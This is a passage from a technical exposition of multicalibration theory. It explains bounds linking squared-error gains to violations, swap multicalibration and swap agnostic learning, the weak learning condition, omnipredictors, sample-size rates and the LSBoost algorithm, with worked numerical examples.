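If h(x)² is at most B, then Δ_v² is at most B times the gain in level set v. Averaging over level sets with weights p_v shows that K2, the weighted average of the squared violations, is at most B times the average gain. K2 is therefore at most α if the best fits reduce the total squared error by no more than α/B. If they reduce it by more, one can replace the old predictions with the fitted ones and repeat the check, which is how Globus-Harris and colleagues turn the theorem into an algorithm.

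The method works only if the regression finds the best function in H, as a regression oracle does by definition. Least squares does this for linear functions, but training a neural network may produce a function far from the best. In that case, a large gain would still prove that f can be improved, but a small gain might only mean that training failed.

### The same bounds for partitions

Alur and colleagues use both directions to connect squared error with indistinguishable sets, in which every function in H has a small covariance with the outcome. Their first lemma shows that if a class is closed under affine transformations and none of its functions reduces squared error relative to f by α² or more in any level set, then the level sets are 2α-indistinguishable with respect to the functions in the class whose values lie between 0 and 1.

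Each of these functions has an average square of at most 1, so its violation is below α by the first direction. The bound of 2α then follows from the identity that splits a violation into a covariance and a calibration error.

The exact identity gives a better constant. If the gain is below α², then in particular Cov(h, y)²/Var(h) is below α², so

|Cov(h, y)| < α · √Var(h) ≤ α/2.

The last step holds because a quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4. The resulting bound is four times tighter than 2α because it treats the calibration error and the covariance together, while the original proof takes the worst case of each separately.

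For the b-only predictor, the best gain is 0.04, so α is 0.2 (or slightly more, since the lemma requires a strict inequality). The lemma then limits covariances to 0.4, which rules nothing out, because the covariance of two quantities between 0 and 1 is never above 0.25. The identity gives a limit of 0.1, which is exactly the covariance of a with the outcome, so no bound smaller than α/2 would be correct.

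The improvement matters more when one starts from a target covariance. To guarantee covariances of at most 0.01, the lemma requires gains below 0.005² = 0.000025, but by the identity, gains below 0.02² = 0.0004 are enough. The second threshold is sixteen times larger, so it is much easier to distinguish from zero in a data set of realistic size.

Their second lemma goes from covariances back to squared error. If S is an α-indistinguishable set for a class of functions with values between 0 and 1, and ȳ is the average outcome in S, then for every h in the class

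E[(y − ȳ)² | x ∈ S] ≤ E[(y − h(x))² | x ∈ S] + 2α.

Within a cell S, predicting h(x) instead of the average outcome ȳ reduces expected squared error by 2Cov(h, y) − E[(h(x) − ȳ)² | x ∈ S], which is at most 2α. With α = 0.01, no function in the class can have a squared error more than 0.02 below that of the cell average. This bound does not require the class to be closed under affine transformations. Alur and colleagues prove it differently, by first averaging h over cases with the same outcome.

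The lemma sharpens a result from *Omnipredictors*, the paper that extended multicalibration to real-valued functions. That result covers many measures of error besides squared error, but Alur and colleagues calculate that for squared error and yes/no outcomes its margin is 4α, compared with 2α under the new lemma. For numerical outcomes, the older approach rounds y to a grid and requires a small covariance between h and each rounded value, so its margin also depends on the grid spacing. With α = 0.001, the margin is about 0.18 even with the best spacing, compared with 0.002 under the new lemma.

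### Competing with a patchwork

The theorem applies to each level set separately, so f can be compared not only with a single function but also with a predictor that uses a different function h_v from H for each value v. This predictor returns h_v(x) when f(x) = v. If f is exactly multicalibrated and H is closed under affine transformations, even this predictor cannot have a lower squared error than f.

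A patchwork can be better than every function it is built from. *Swap Agnostic Learning, or Characterizing Omniprediction via Multicalibration* (Gopalan, Kim and Reingold, 2023) gives an example with four equally common types. Here it is with the features recoded as 0 and 1.

| Type (a, b) | True probability f* | Best linear function | Patchwork of two linear functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
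| (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.875 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| **Squared error** | **0.094** | **0.109** | **0.094** |

The best linear function is 0.125 + 0.75b. It does not depend on a, because a raises the probability by 0.25 when b = 0 and lowers it by 0.25 when b = 1, so the two effects cancel. This predictor is calibrated and multiaccurate, and no linear function has a lower squared error. But it has two level sets, and the patchwork can use a different linear function on each. It uses 0.25a where f returned 0.125 and 1 − 0.25a where f returned 0.875, which matches f* exactly and reduces the squared error by 1/64, or about 0.016. The predictor also fails the multicalibration test, since a has a violation of 0.0625 in the first level set and −0.0625 in the second.

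Globus-Harris and colleagues compare this property to having no swap regret, a concept from the study of repeated decisions. Ordinary regret is the loss a forecaster could have avoided by following one fixed alternative throughout. Swap regret is the loss the forecaster could have avoided by choosing a separate replacement for each forecast value, such as replacing every 0.4 with 0.5 and every 0.7 with 0.6.

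Foster and Vohra used this idea in the 1990s to characterise calibration. If the only replacements allowed are constants, the largest possible reduction in squared error on a level set is (v − ȳ)², the first term of the exact identity. The average of this quantity over level sets is the mean squared calibration error, so a forecaster is calibrated exactly when no such replacement would have reduced its squared error. Multicalibration allows any function in H as a replacement. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) starts from the same interpretation and obtains guarantees against a stronger benchmark by allowing richer updates to the predictor.

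### Swap multicalibration

Testing one function on all the level sets is equivalent to testing a different one on each when multicalibration is exact, because every violation is zero, but the choice matters when small violations remain. The ordinary error is the largest K1 of any single h in H, where K1 is the sum over v of p_v · |Δ_v|.

Swap multicalibration, which Gopalan, Kim and Reingold introduced, takes the worst function in each level set before adding up:

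the sum over v of p_v · (the largest value of |Δ_v| over all h in H).

The swap error is never smaller than the ordinary error, and it can be much larger. Suppose f takes 100 equally common values, and half of each level set is a group with an average residual of 0.2. The group's indicator then has a violation of 0.1 in that level set and zero in the others. If H consists of these 100 indicators, the ordinary error is 0.1/100 = 0.001, because each indicator has a violation in only one level set. The swap error is 0.1, because in every level set one of the indicators has a violation of 0.1.

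*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* proves that, for a predictor with m values, the swap error is at most m times the ordinary error, and that this ratio can reach m even for very simple classes.

The swap version also gives a more useful guarantee about individual predictions. If the swap error is 0.01, the level sets where at least one h has a violation of 0.1 or more together contain at most 10 percent of the population. With a small ordinary error, different functions can still fail in different level sets, so there may be no prediction at which every function passes.

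Gopalan, Kim and Reingold nevertheless argue that the two versions are essentially one notion. Existing algorithms search each level set separately for a violation, so they already produce swap-multicalibrated predictors. It is also possible to convert a predictor by rounding. If its ordinary error is α, rounding its predictions to a grid of width δ moves none of them by more than δ and gives a swap error of at most

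2√(α/δ) + δ.

Rounding helps because it merges level sets. In the example with 100 groups, merging ten level sets into one dilutes each group's violation from 0.1 to about 0.01, apart from the error that rounding itself adds. But the guarantee weakens considerably, since an ordinary error of 0.001 and a grid of width 0.1 give a bound of 0.3, which is too weak to be much use. To get a bound of 0.03 with a grid of width 0.01, the ordinary error has to be one millionth. So the two notions are close for someone designing an algorithm, but a small ordinary error in an existing predictor with many values is weak evidence that its swap error is small.

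### Equivalence with swap agnostic learning

Agnostic learning means finding a predictor whose loss is close to that of the best function in H, without assuming that H contains f*. Gopalan, Kim and Reingold define a swap version as a game. One player chooses f, and an opponent who has seen f then chooses a function h_v for each level set. f is a swap agnostic learner with error ε if its average loss exceeds the average loss of predicting with h_v wherever f = v by at most ε.

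They prove that, for squared error, this is equivalent to swap multicalibration, up to a change in the size of the error. Their result assumes that H contains the constants 0 and 1, contains −h whenever it contains h, and includes only functions with values between −1 and 1. It does not require affine closure. The opponent may use weighted sums of functions in H whose absolute weights add up to at most 2.

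The proof for squared error uses the same algebra as before. Let s_v be the largest absolute violation of any function in H at v, so the swap error s is the average of s_v. Let h_v be the function with this violation, with its sign reversed if necessary. The opponent can play v + s_v · h_v, in which the weights v and s_v are each at most 1. The opponent then gains at least s_v² in the level set, because the average square of h_v is at most 1. The average of s_v² is at least s², so the best patchwork gains at least s².

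In the other direction, let g be any weighted sum that the opponent may use. It gains at most 2E_v[(g(x) − v)(y − v)]. The part with g is at most 2s_v, because the weights add up to at most 2, and the part with the constant v is at most s_v, because H contains the constant 1. So g gains at most 6s_v. If ε is the gain of the best patchwork, then

s² ≤ ε ≤ 6s.

Gopalan, Kim and Reingold note that the first half of the theorem by Globus-Harris and colleagues already shows that a swap agnostic learner is multicalibrated. They define swap multicalibration and show that it and swap agnostic learning imply each other, even when the guarantees are approximate.

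The square in this inequality affects how much data learning requires. *Improved Bounds for Swap Multicalibration and Swap Omniprediction* (2025) shows that a sample size proportional to about ε^(−2.5) is enough for a swap agnostic error of ε. By the first half of the theorem, the same rate applies to swap multicalibration if one measures the violations by their average square. If one measures them by their average absolute value, an error of ε requires an average square of ε², and the sample size becomes proportional to about ε^(−5). Halving the error then requires about 32 times as much data instead of about six times.

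The equivalence extends beyond squared error. An omnipredictor performs at least nearly as well as every function in H under many loss functions, after an adjustment to its outputs that depends only on the loss function. Swap omniprediction requires this even when the loss function and the comparison function h vary by level set. For yes/no outcomes, Gopalan, Kim and Reingold prove that swap multicalibration is equivalent to swap omniprediction for all convex loss functions that meet mild technical conditions. A predictor that no patchwork can substantially improve in squared error is therefore also hard to improve under any of these losses.

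The equivalence fails without the swaps. The best linear function in the table above is an omnipredictor for a family of losses that includes squared error and the logistic loss commonly used to train classifiers, so no single linear function does better under any of them. But it is not multicalibrated, and the patchwork beats it by 1/64.

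## How the choice of function class decides what the guarantee is worth

A predictor can be multicalibrated and still be poor. In the earlier example, the outcome is yes with probability 0.8 when the features a and b differ and 0.2 when they are equal. The constant predictor 0.5 is exactly multicalibrated with respect to linear functions of a and b, but its squared error is 0.25, compared with 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for f*.

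The difference of 0.09 is the variance of f* inside the predictor's only level set, since every true probability is 0.3 away from 0.5. Fitting linear functions of a and b does not reveal it, because the best fit is the constant 0.5. If H also contains the indicator of a ≠ b, a single regression removes the whole difference. The indicator has a covariance of 0.15 with the outcome and a variance of 0.25, so regressing on it reduces the squared error by 0.15²/0.25 = 0.09.

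For a calibrated predictor and yes/no outcomes, the variance of the true probability f* within the level set where the prediction is v lies between 0 and v(1 − v). It reaches the upper limit when every true probability in the level set is 0 or 1. At v = 0.5, the squared error is 0.25, and anywhere from none to all of it may be avoidable. At v = 0.02, the avoidable part is at most 0.0196. Multicalibration limits only the variation that functions in H can capture. A richer model, or a person who recognises the pattern, might capture the rest.

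A large class gives no protection if its members are unrelated to the outcome. Globus-Harris and colleagues point out that a constant predictor is still approximately multicalibrated when H consists of very many randomly chosen groups. Suppose there are a million equally common inputs, half with a true probability of 0.2 and half with 0.8, and that each group includes each input with probability 1/2. The violation of the constant 0.5 for such a group averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.3/(2 × 1,000) = 0.00015. Even among a billion groups, the largest violation would almost certainly be below 0.0015, although the predictor's squared error is 0.09 above that of f*.

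### The weak learning condition

Globus-Harris and colleagues identify the property H needs, the weak learning condition. H satisfies it if, for every set S of inputs with positive probability, some h in H has a lower squared error on S than the best constant whenever f* does. The improvement from h can be tiny even when the improvement from f* is large.

When the class H is closed under affine transformations, the condition has an equivalent form in terms of covariance. For a given h, the best function c·h + d reduces squared error by Cov(h, y)²/Var(h) compared with the best constant, so the condition requires that some h in H have nonzero covariance with the outcome wherever f* varies.

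Linear functions violate the condition in the a ≠ b example, where S can be the whole population. They satisfy it if f* is itself linear, as in the earlier example with f* = 0.2 + 0.4a + 0.2b, but f* does not have to belong to H. They also satisfy it in the patchwork example, although no linear function matches the true probabilities of 0, 0.25, 1 and 0.75. This is because b has a positive covariance with the outcome over the whole population, and on any set of three or fewer types, some linear function equals f* exactly. When the four types are equally common, linear functions violate the condition only if f* varies and depends solely on whether a equals b.

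By the main theorem, if a class H is closed under affine transformations, then every predictor multicalibrated with respect to H is Bayes-optimal if and only if H satisfies the weak learning condition. The word "every" is essential because f* is Bayes-optimal and multicalibrated with respect to any class, so at least one such predictor exists even when H fails the condition.

The proof assumes that predictors take countably many values. Suppose first that H satisfies the weak learning condition and that f is multicalibrated but has a higher squared error than f*. Then f* has a lower error than f on some level set {f = v} that has positive probability. Since H contains the constant functions, f is calibrated, and v is the best constant prediction on this level set. The weak learning condition then implies that some h in H has a lower error than v there. The previous section showed that a calibrated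 predictor that can be improved this way is not multicalibrated, which is a contradiction.

For the converse, suppose H violates the condition on some set S, so that f* varies on S but no function in H improves on the best constant there. Define f to equal f* outside S and the average outcome ȳ inside S. Its squared error exceeds that of f* by the probability of S times the variance of f* within S, so f is not Bayes-optimal.

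The predictor is still multicalibrated. The average residual is zero at every input outside S, whatever h is. Inside S, the average of h(x)(y − ȳ) is the covariance of h with the outcome, which must be zero because otherwise some function c·h + d would improve on the constant. The level set with value ȳ may also contain inputs outside S where f* equals ȳ, but these add nothing to the violation. In the a ≠ b example, S is the whole population and this construction gives the constant 0.5.

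The first half of the proof uses the condition only on the level sets of f, so a predictor can be Bayes-optimal even if H violates the condition on other sets. But nobody knows the level sets before building the predictor, and the second half shows that any set on which H violates the condition could be a level set.

### Which functions are enough?

The theorem answers a question that Burhanpurkar, Deng and colleagues (2021) asked in *Scaffolding Sets*: can we find a small collection of groups such that every predictor multicalibrated on them is accurate, and not merely calibrated? Their sufficient condition is that the collection contains the level sets of f*. Each of these groups consists of the inputs with some true probability u. The group's members average u in every level set of f, so f can be calibrated on the group only if it predicts u for all of them. If f* takes only the values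 0, 0.01, ..., 1, then 101 groups are enough.

Globus-Harris and colleagues call this a strong learning assumption, because a class that contains these groups already contains the main components of f*. The weak learning condition is less demanding. In the patchwork example, each of the four types has a different true probability, so each level set of f* is a single type. Linear functions of a and b satisfy the weak condition even though none of them is the indicator of a single type.

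The theorem doesn't provide a way to find a suitable class. Burhanpurkar and colleagues give a method for constructing groups from a representation of the data, such as the output of a neural network's middle layers. They prove that the groups approximate the level sets of f* under certain assumptions about the representation. They also give an example in which a network architecture is rich enough to find these groups but not to compute f*. But they say that it is impossible in general to detect whether such a method has succeeded.

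The weak learning condition has the same drawback, since it refers to the unknown f*. For example, every input in one population might have a true probability of 0.5, while in another each input has a fixed outcome, yes or no, that was assigned at random. If no input occurs twice in the data, samples from the two populations look alike. The constant 0.5 is Bayes-optimal in the first population, but all of the constant's squared error is avoidable in the second.

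Making H as rich as possible could avoid the problem, but it requires far more data. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, consider a predictor that must compete with all functions of the inputs, under every bounded loss function that rewards predicting the true probability. They prove that this is as hard as estimating f* itself, up to a square and constant factors. If we know only that f* is Lipschitz in k features, the average error of an estimate cannot shrink faster than n^(−1/(k+2)), where n is the number of cases. With ten features, halving the error then takes about 2¹² = 4,096 times as much data.

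In a simulation, Globus-Harris and colleagues generated a million points from a hilly surface over two features and repeatedly refitted each level set with functions from H. The predictor recovered the surface on new data when H contained regression trees, but not when H contained linear functions.

### How small the multicalibration error has to be

The theorem covers only exact multicalibration, and a predictor that is close to multicalibrated can still have a large error. In a slightly changed version of the a ≠ b example, the true probabilities are 0.2 for type (0, 0), 0.8 for (0, 1), 0.81 for (1, 0) and 0.21 for (1, 1). Here a has a small effect of its own, and linear functions satisfy the weak learning condition. But the constant predictor 0.505 has a K2 of only 0.000025 with respect to linear functions with values between −1 and 1, even though its squared error is still 0.09 above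 that of f*.

The approximate version of the theorem therefore uses a stricter condition. Let m be the number of level sets and γ a positive number. On every set S with a probability above γ/m, if f* improves on the best constant by more than γ, then some h in H must also improve on it by more than γ. Under this condition, if f has a K2 of at most

γ³/(16m)

for all functions in H with values between −1 and 1, then its squared error exceeds that of f* by at most 3γ. For γ = 0.05 and 20 level sets, K2 must be below about 4 × 10⁻⁷ to guarantee an excess error of at most 0.15.

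The proof shows why the number is so small. Suppose the excess error is above 0.15. Level sets that each hold at most γ/m = 0.25 percent of the population contribute at most 0.05 in total, so some larger level set must have an excess above 0.10. The bound on K2 also limits calibration error, so v is within γ/4 = 0.0125 of the average outcome in this level set. The squared error of f* is therefore more than 0.05 below that of predicting the average outcome, and by the condition the same is true of some h. By the argument of the previous section, the covariance of h with the outcome is above 0.025. After allowing for the calibration error, the violation is still above 0.0125. This level set therefore contributes more than 0.0025 × 0.0125², or about 4 × 10⁻⁷, to K2, which contradicts the bound.

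The last steps assume that the h supplied by the weak learning condition has values between −1 and 1, although the theorem does not state this. If h takes much larger values, we have to scale it down before the bound on K2 applies, and this shrinks its violation.

In practice, verifying such a bound takes an enormous sample, because chance gives even a flawless predictor a K2 above zero on a finite sample. If h is 1 or −1 everywhere and outcomes are close to evenly split, the expected K2 of a flawless predictor is about 0.25m/n for n cases and m level sets, or 5/n with 20 level sets. This falls to 4 × 10⁻⁷ at about 13 million cases, and that is for a single h. A K2 that small guarantees only an excess of at most 0.15, which does not rule out the constant predictor in the a ≠ b example, whose excess is 0.09. To guarantee an excess of at most 0.03, K2 would have to be 125 times smaller, which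 by the same calculation takes about 1.6 billion cases.

These figures describe the worst case, in which all the error that matters is in one small level set and H barely detects it. The converse in the same theorem is much looser. If H violates the condition, some perfectly calibrated predictor has a K2 of at most γ and an excess error of at least γ²/m. With the numbers above, that means a K2 of up to 0.05 and an excess of at least 0.000125. The theorem does not cover the wide range of K2 values between the two results.

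We get more usable figures if we assume instead that, in every level set, the best function in H achieves at least a share κ of the improvement that f* would achieve. Then the excess error of f is at most the total gain from the best fits divided by κ. If κ is 0.1 and the best fits reduce squared error by 0.002, the excess is at most 0.02. But κ is no easier to observe than f*, and it would be only about 0.0003 for the constant predictor in the modified a ≠ b example.

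### Competing with a richer class

Comparing f with f* may be too ambitious, and it is often enough for f to be at least as good as every function in a second class C, which may be richer than H. Globus-Harris and colleagues adapt the weak learning condition to this purpose. The condition relative to C requires that, for every set S with positive probability, if some function in C has a lower squared error on S than the best constant, then some function in H does too.

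They prove that if f is calibrated and multicalibrated with respect to H, and H satisfies the condition relative to C, then no function in C has a lower squared error than f. As before, a function in C with a lower overall error would have a lower error than f's value v in some level set. By the condition, some h in H would then have a lower error than v there, so f would fail the test for h. This proof does not require affine closure. If both classes are closed under affine transformations, f is also multicalibrated with respect to C.

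Multicalibration with respect to a simple class can guarantee accuracy relative to a much richer one, as depth-one regression trees show. Such a tree splits the cases once, on a single feature, and predicts one number on each side. An additive model gives each feature a curve of any shape and adds up the results. If an additive model improves on the best constant in a level set S, it has a nonzero covariance with the outcome there, so at least one of its curves does too. A sum of steps can approximate any curve, so some single step also has a nonzero covariance with the outcome, and a step is a depth-one tree. A predictor that is exactly multicalibrated with respect to depth-one trees is therefore at least as accurate as every additive model.

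This doesn't extend to trees of depth two. In the a ≠ b example, a tree that splits on a and then on b equals f*, but a tree with only one split doesn't reduce the squared error.

The simpler class also requires a more precise test. Suppose 100 independent features contribute equally to a linear function that reduces squared error by 0.05 in some level set. Each feature alone reduces it by 0.0005, so someone who ignores gains below 0.001 would miss the whole improvement.

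With 20 level sets, the general approximate theorem requires a K2 below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ with respect to H to guarantee a K2 of at most 0.01 for functions in C with values between −1 and 1. No data set could confirm a value that small. The theorem is a reason to expect that a simple class will be enough, but its constants give no practical threshold.

### One predictor for many losses

So far the comparison has been in squared error, but people who use a prediction often care about something else. Gopalan and colleagues give the example of a predicted probability of infection, which might inform whether someone should go out for a walk and whether they should work in a nursing home. The consequences of a mistake are very different in the two cases. Normally one would train a separate model for each decision, but a single omnipredictor can serve for all of them.

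Let ℓ(y, t) be the loss from taking action t when the outcome is y. If y is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the expected loss is pℓ(1, t) + (1 − p)ℓ(0, t). Write k(p) for the action that minimises it. For squared error, k(p) = p. For the absolute loss |y − t|, k(p) is 1 if p is at least 1/2 and 0 otherwise. In the umbrella example from the first section, k(p) is to carry the umbrella whenever p is at least 0.1. A predictor f is an omnipredictor with respect to H if, for every loss in some family, taking the action k(f(x)) gives an expected loss close to that of the best function in H. Since k depends on the loss but not on the data, switching to another loss in the family requires no retraining.

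A single function from H usually can't do this, even with an adjustment. Suppose the probability of yes is a/(a + b), where a and b now range from 0.1 to 1. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best rule is to answer yes when a is at least b. If missing a yes is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best rule is to answer yes when 9a is at least b. The boundary for each rule is a straight line, but the two lines have different slopes, and adjusting the output of one linear function can't change the slope of its boundary.

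Multicalibrated predictors do have this property. Gopalan and colleagues assume that the outcome is yes or no and that the loss is convex and L-Lipschitz in t. Convexity means that the average of two actions never costs more than the average of their costs, and L limits how fast the loss can change with t. If the absolute covariance of each h with the outcome is at most α on average over the cells, and f predicts the average outcome in each cell, then

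expected loss of k(f(x)) ≤ expected loss of h(x) + 2αL for every h in H.

With α = 0.01 and L = 1, the margin is 0.02. Some common losses, such as the exponential loss, are Lipschitz only over a limited range of actions, which adds a small term to the margin.

To prove the bound, consider one cell in which a share p of cases ends in yes. Let h₁ be the average of h over the yes cases, h₀ its average over the no cases, and h̄ its average over the whole cell. Replacing h(x) with h₁ for every yes and h₀ for every no gives a rule that requires knowing the outcome, but because the loss is convex, its expected loss is no higher than that of h.

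Next, replace both h₁ and h₀ by h̄. For yes/no outcomes,

Cov(h, y) = p(h₁ − h̄) = (1 − p)(h̄ − h₀),

so this raises the expected loss by at most L · p|h₁ − h̄| + L · (1 − p)|h₀ − h̄| = 2L|Cov(h, y)|. The result is a constant action on the cell, and k(p) is by definition the best constant action. Averaging over the cells gives the bound.

The b-only predictor from the first section shows the effect of a large covariance. Under absolute loss, its adjusted version predicts yes when b = 1 and is wrong in 40 percent of cases. Predicting yes when a = 1 is wrong in only 30 percent. The covariance of a with the outcome is 0.1 in each cell, so the theorem allows a difference of up to 0.2 between the error rates, and the actual difference is 0.1.

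The same guarantee covers weighted sums of functions in H, with a margin of 2αLW if the absolute weights add up to at most W. A bound on K2 also gives a margin. Globus-Harris and colleagues show that if K2 is at most α for functions with values between −1 and 1, the average absolute covariance is at most 2√α. A K2 of 0.0001 therefore gives a margin of 0.04L.

Gopalan and colleagues extend the result to subgroups. If H contains all depth-five decision trees, then within any subgroup that a depth-two tree can define, the predictor competes with every depth-three tree. The margin grows in inverse proportion to the size of the subgroup. With α = 0.01, L = 1 and functions no larger than 1, it could be as large as 0.4 in a subgroup containing 10 percent of the population, too large to be of much use.

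### What omniprediction does not cover

The omnipredictor guarantee compares a predictor only with the functions in H. In the a ≠ b example, the constant 0.5 is an omnipredictor for linear functions, with a margin of zero. But under absolute loss, any adjustment of this constant is wrong half the time on average, while the rule based on f* is wrong only 20 percent of the time.

The omnipredictor may even do worse than simple rules based on functions in H. In this example, answering yes when a + b is at least 1 is wrong in 35 percent of cases, which is better than the omnipredictor does. This rule applies a cutoff to a linear function, so it is not itself linear. Gopalan and colleagues prove the same point with three features, where a cutoff rule is wrong 25 percent of the time and the omnipredictor 50 percent. The omnipredictor is therefore guaranteed to compete with linear classifiers only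 if H includes the cutoff rules themselves. The same example shows that the guarantee can fail for losses that are not convex.

When outcomes are numerical, predicting the mean is not enough to find the best prediction for every loss. Gopalan and colleagues describe an outcome that is 0 with probability 0.4 and otherwise spread evenly between 0.8 and 1. The best prediction under squared error is the mean, 0.54, but the best under absolute loss is the median, about 0.83, which cannot be computed from the mean alone. Their omnipredictor therefore predicts a whole distribution, which is why their version of the condition, described earlier, covers every interval of outcomes.

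### Omniprediction with less than multicalibration

Recent work has found cheaper ways to obtain omnipredictors. It builds on an argument from 2023 that compares real outcomes with simulated ones, drawn so that each case ends in yes with probability f(x). In the simulation f is the true probability, so k(f(x)) is the best possible action and h cannot have a lower expected loss. It remains to check that the real losses are close to the simulated ones. Write Δℓ(t) = ℓ(1, t) − ℓ(0, t). For yes/no outcomes, the loss is ℓ(0, t) + y · Δℓ(t), so the real expected loss of h minus its simulated expected loss equals

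E[Δℓ(h(x)) · (y − f(x))].

This difference is a multiaccuracy violation for the function Δℓ(h(x)). The corresponding difference for k(f(x)) has Δℓ(k(f(x))) in place of Δℓ(h(x)). Since Δℓ(k(f(x))) depends only on the prediction, the second difference is small if f is calibrated. If both differences are at most ε, f is an omnipredictor with a margin of 2ε.

For squared error, Δℓ(t) is 1 − 2t, and for the logistic loss it is −t. Multiaccuracy with respect to linear functions is therefore enough for both, which explains why the best linear function in the patchwork example was an omnipredictor for these losses.

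Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, show that even full calibration is unnecessary. For each cutoff θ, they give weight 1 to cases with predictions below θ and −1 to those above it, and require the weighted average residual to be small. Suppose f has 100 equally common values, alternately 0.1 too high and 0.1 too low. Its average calibration error is 0.1, but the errors on each side of any cutoff nearly cancel, so the weighted average is at most 0.002. Such errors do little harm to decisions because, as Gibbs and Tibshirani explain, any loss that rewards predicting the true probability is a mixture of losses from decisions with a single cutoff.

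This weaker requirement needs much less data. The sample size in the 2023 work grew as ε^(−10), whereas Okoroafor and colleagues need only about ε^(−2), nearly the same as for minimising a single loss. Gibbs and Tibshirani prove that calibration combined with multiaccuracy is harder, even when H contains a single function. Calibration is easiest to achieve with a few distinct predictions, each covering many cases, while multiaccuracy may require many predictions to follow h. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* reports that multicalibration is harder still.

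| Goal | Growth in sample size for error ε | Extra data to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Minimising one loss | ε^(−2) | 4 times |
| Omniprediction | ε^(−2) | 4 times |
| Calibration and multiaccuracy | at least ε^(−2.5) | at least 5.7 times |
| Multicalibration | ε^(−3) | 8 times |

These rates leave out constants, logarithmic factors and the dependence on the complexity of H.

The method of Okoroafor and colleagues produces a randomized predictor, which may give two patients with identical records different risk scores. Gibbs and Tibshirani avoid this with an algorithm that achieves the same rate for losses defined by rewards for reporting true probabilities. In their experiments on simulated data and sales forecasts, it performed better than methods that aim for calibration and multiaccuracy or multicalibration. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) also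 obtains omnipredictors without randomization, from multiaccuracy and the cutoff form of calibration. According to *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (2026), randomization still reduces the amount of data needed to achieve full calibration and multiaccuracy together, but not multicalibration.

The less demanding conditions do not replace multicalibration when the aim is to get close to f*. In the patchwork example, linear functions satisfy the weak learning condition, so every predictor that is multicalibrated with respect to them equals f*. The best linear function meets the less demanding conditions but does not equal f*.

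## Building the predictor by refitting each level set

If some function in H has lower squared error than the constant v on a level set, that function can replace v there. Repeating this until no function in H substantially lowers the squared error on any level set gives a multicalibrated predictor. The first algorithm for multicalibration made smaller corrections, one group at a time.

### Correcting one group at a time

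The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues starts by predicting 1/2 for everyone and divides the range of predictions into intervals of width λ. For each group and interval, it compares the average outcome with the average prediction among group members whose predictions lie in that interval. If there are enough such members and the averages differ noticeably, it adds the average outcome minus the average prediction to each member's prediction and clips the results to the range from 0 to 1. It repeats this until nothing needs correcting, then replaces the predictions in each interval with their average.

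The search must end because every correction brings the predictor closer to f*. If the corrected cases make up a share β of the population and their average residual is δ, adding δ to their predictions reduces the average squared distance from f* by βδ². This distance starts at no more than 1/4 and cannot fall below zero. With tolerance α and groups that each make up at least a share s of the population, the number of corrections is at most proportional to 1/(α³λs).

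In the four-type example, where f* = 0.2 + 0.4a + 0.2b, suppose the groups are a = 0, a = 1, b = 0 and b = 1, the averages are exact and the tolerance is small. The first two corrections move the predictions to 0.3 for a = 0 and 0.7 for a = 1, which lowers the squared error from 0.25 to 0.21. The next four corrections, one for each group defined by b in each of the two level sets, produce the true probabilities 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and lower the error to 0.20.

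The search takes the most computation. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) notes that the algorithm's time and memory grow at least in proportion to the number of groups. With 50 yes/no attributes, there are about 3.7 million groups defined by the values of four attributes. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that a learning algorithm for the class can do the search when the class has a convenient structure. They also prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the running time must in the worst case grow as some power of the number of groups.

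### LSBoost

Globus-Harris and colleagues replace the search over groups with ordinary regression. Their algorithm is called LSBoost, for "Level Set Boost" or "Least Squares Boost". The user chooses a target α for K2, the weighted average of the squared violations, and a bound B on h(x)² for the functions that the guarantee should cover. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Set m = 2B/α and round the predictions of some initial predictor to the nearest multiple of 1/m.
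2. In each level set, find the function in H with the lowest squared error on the cases there.
3. Replace the old prediction v with the values of this function, and round them to the nearest multiple of 1/m. Values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1.
4. If the total squared error has fallen by at least α/(2B), return to step 2. Otherwise, discard the last round and output the predictor from before it.

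The regressions in step 2 may use any function in H, however large its values. The bound B affects only the grid, the stopping rule and the guarantee.

For a new case, the final predictor starts with the initial prediction, applies the function fitted for that value in the first round, rounds the result, applies the function fitted for the new value in the second round, and so on. It therefore has to store all the fitted functions. With m = 200 there are 201 possible predictions, so ten rounds produce up to 2,010 functions.

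### Why it halts with a multicalibrated predictor

Every round that LSBoost keeps lowers the squared error by at least α/(2B). The error is at most 1 at the start and never negative, so the algorithm keeps at most 2B/α rounds. One more round, which it discards, triggers the stop.

To prove that the output f is α-approximately multicalibrated, suppose it is not. Then some h in H with h(x)² at most B has K2 above α. As shown earlier, if the violation in a level set is Δ_v, the best function in H has squared error at least Δ_v²/B lower than the constant v there. Averaged over the level sets, this reduction is at least K2/B, so the refit in the discarded round must have reduced the squared error by more than α/B before rounding.

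Rounding can undo only part of this reduction. It moves a prediction between 0 and 1 by at most 1/(2m). If the rounded prediction is r and the unrounded one is r + d, the squared error on a case with outcome y changes by

(r − y)² − (r + d − y)² = 2d(y − r) − d²,

which is at most 2|d|, and so at most 1/m. Predictions outside the range from 0 to 1 only improve when they move to the nearest end of it. Since m = 2B/α, rounding adds at most α/(2B) to the error. The discarded round therefore reduced the error by more than α/B − α/(2B) = α/(2B) after rounding. But then the algorithm would have kept it, which is a contradiction.

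### The algorithm on the four-type example

Let H be the class of one-split regression trees, and let B = 1 and α = 0.01. Then m = 200, and the algorithm stops when a round reduces the error by less than 0.005. The initial predictor is the constant 0.5.

| Round | Level sets refitted | Best split | New predictions | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | a | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.21 |
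| 2 | 0.3, 0.7 | b in both | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | None helps | No change | 0.20 |

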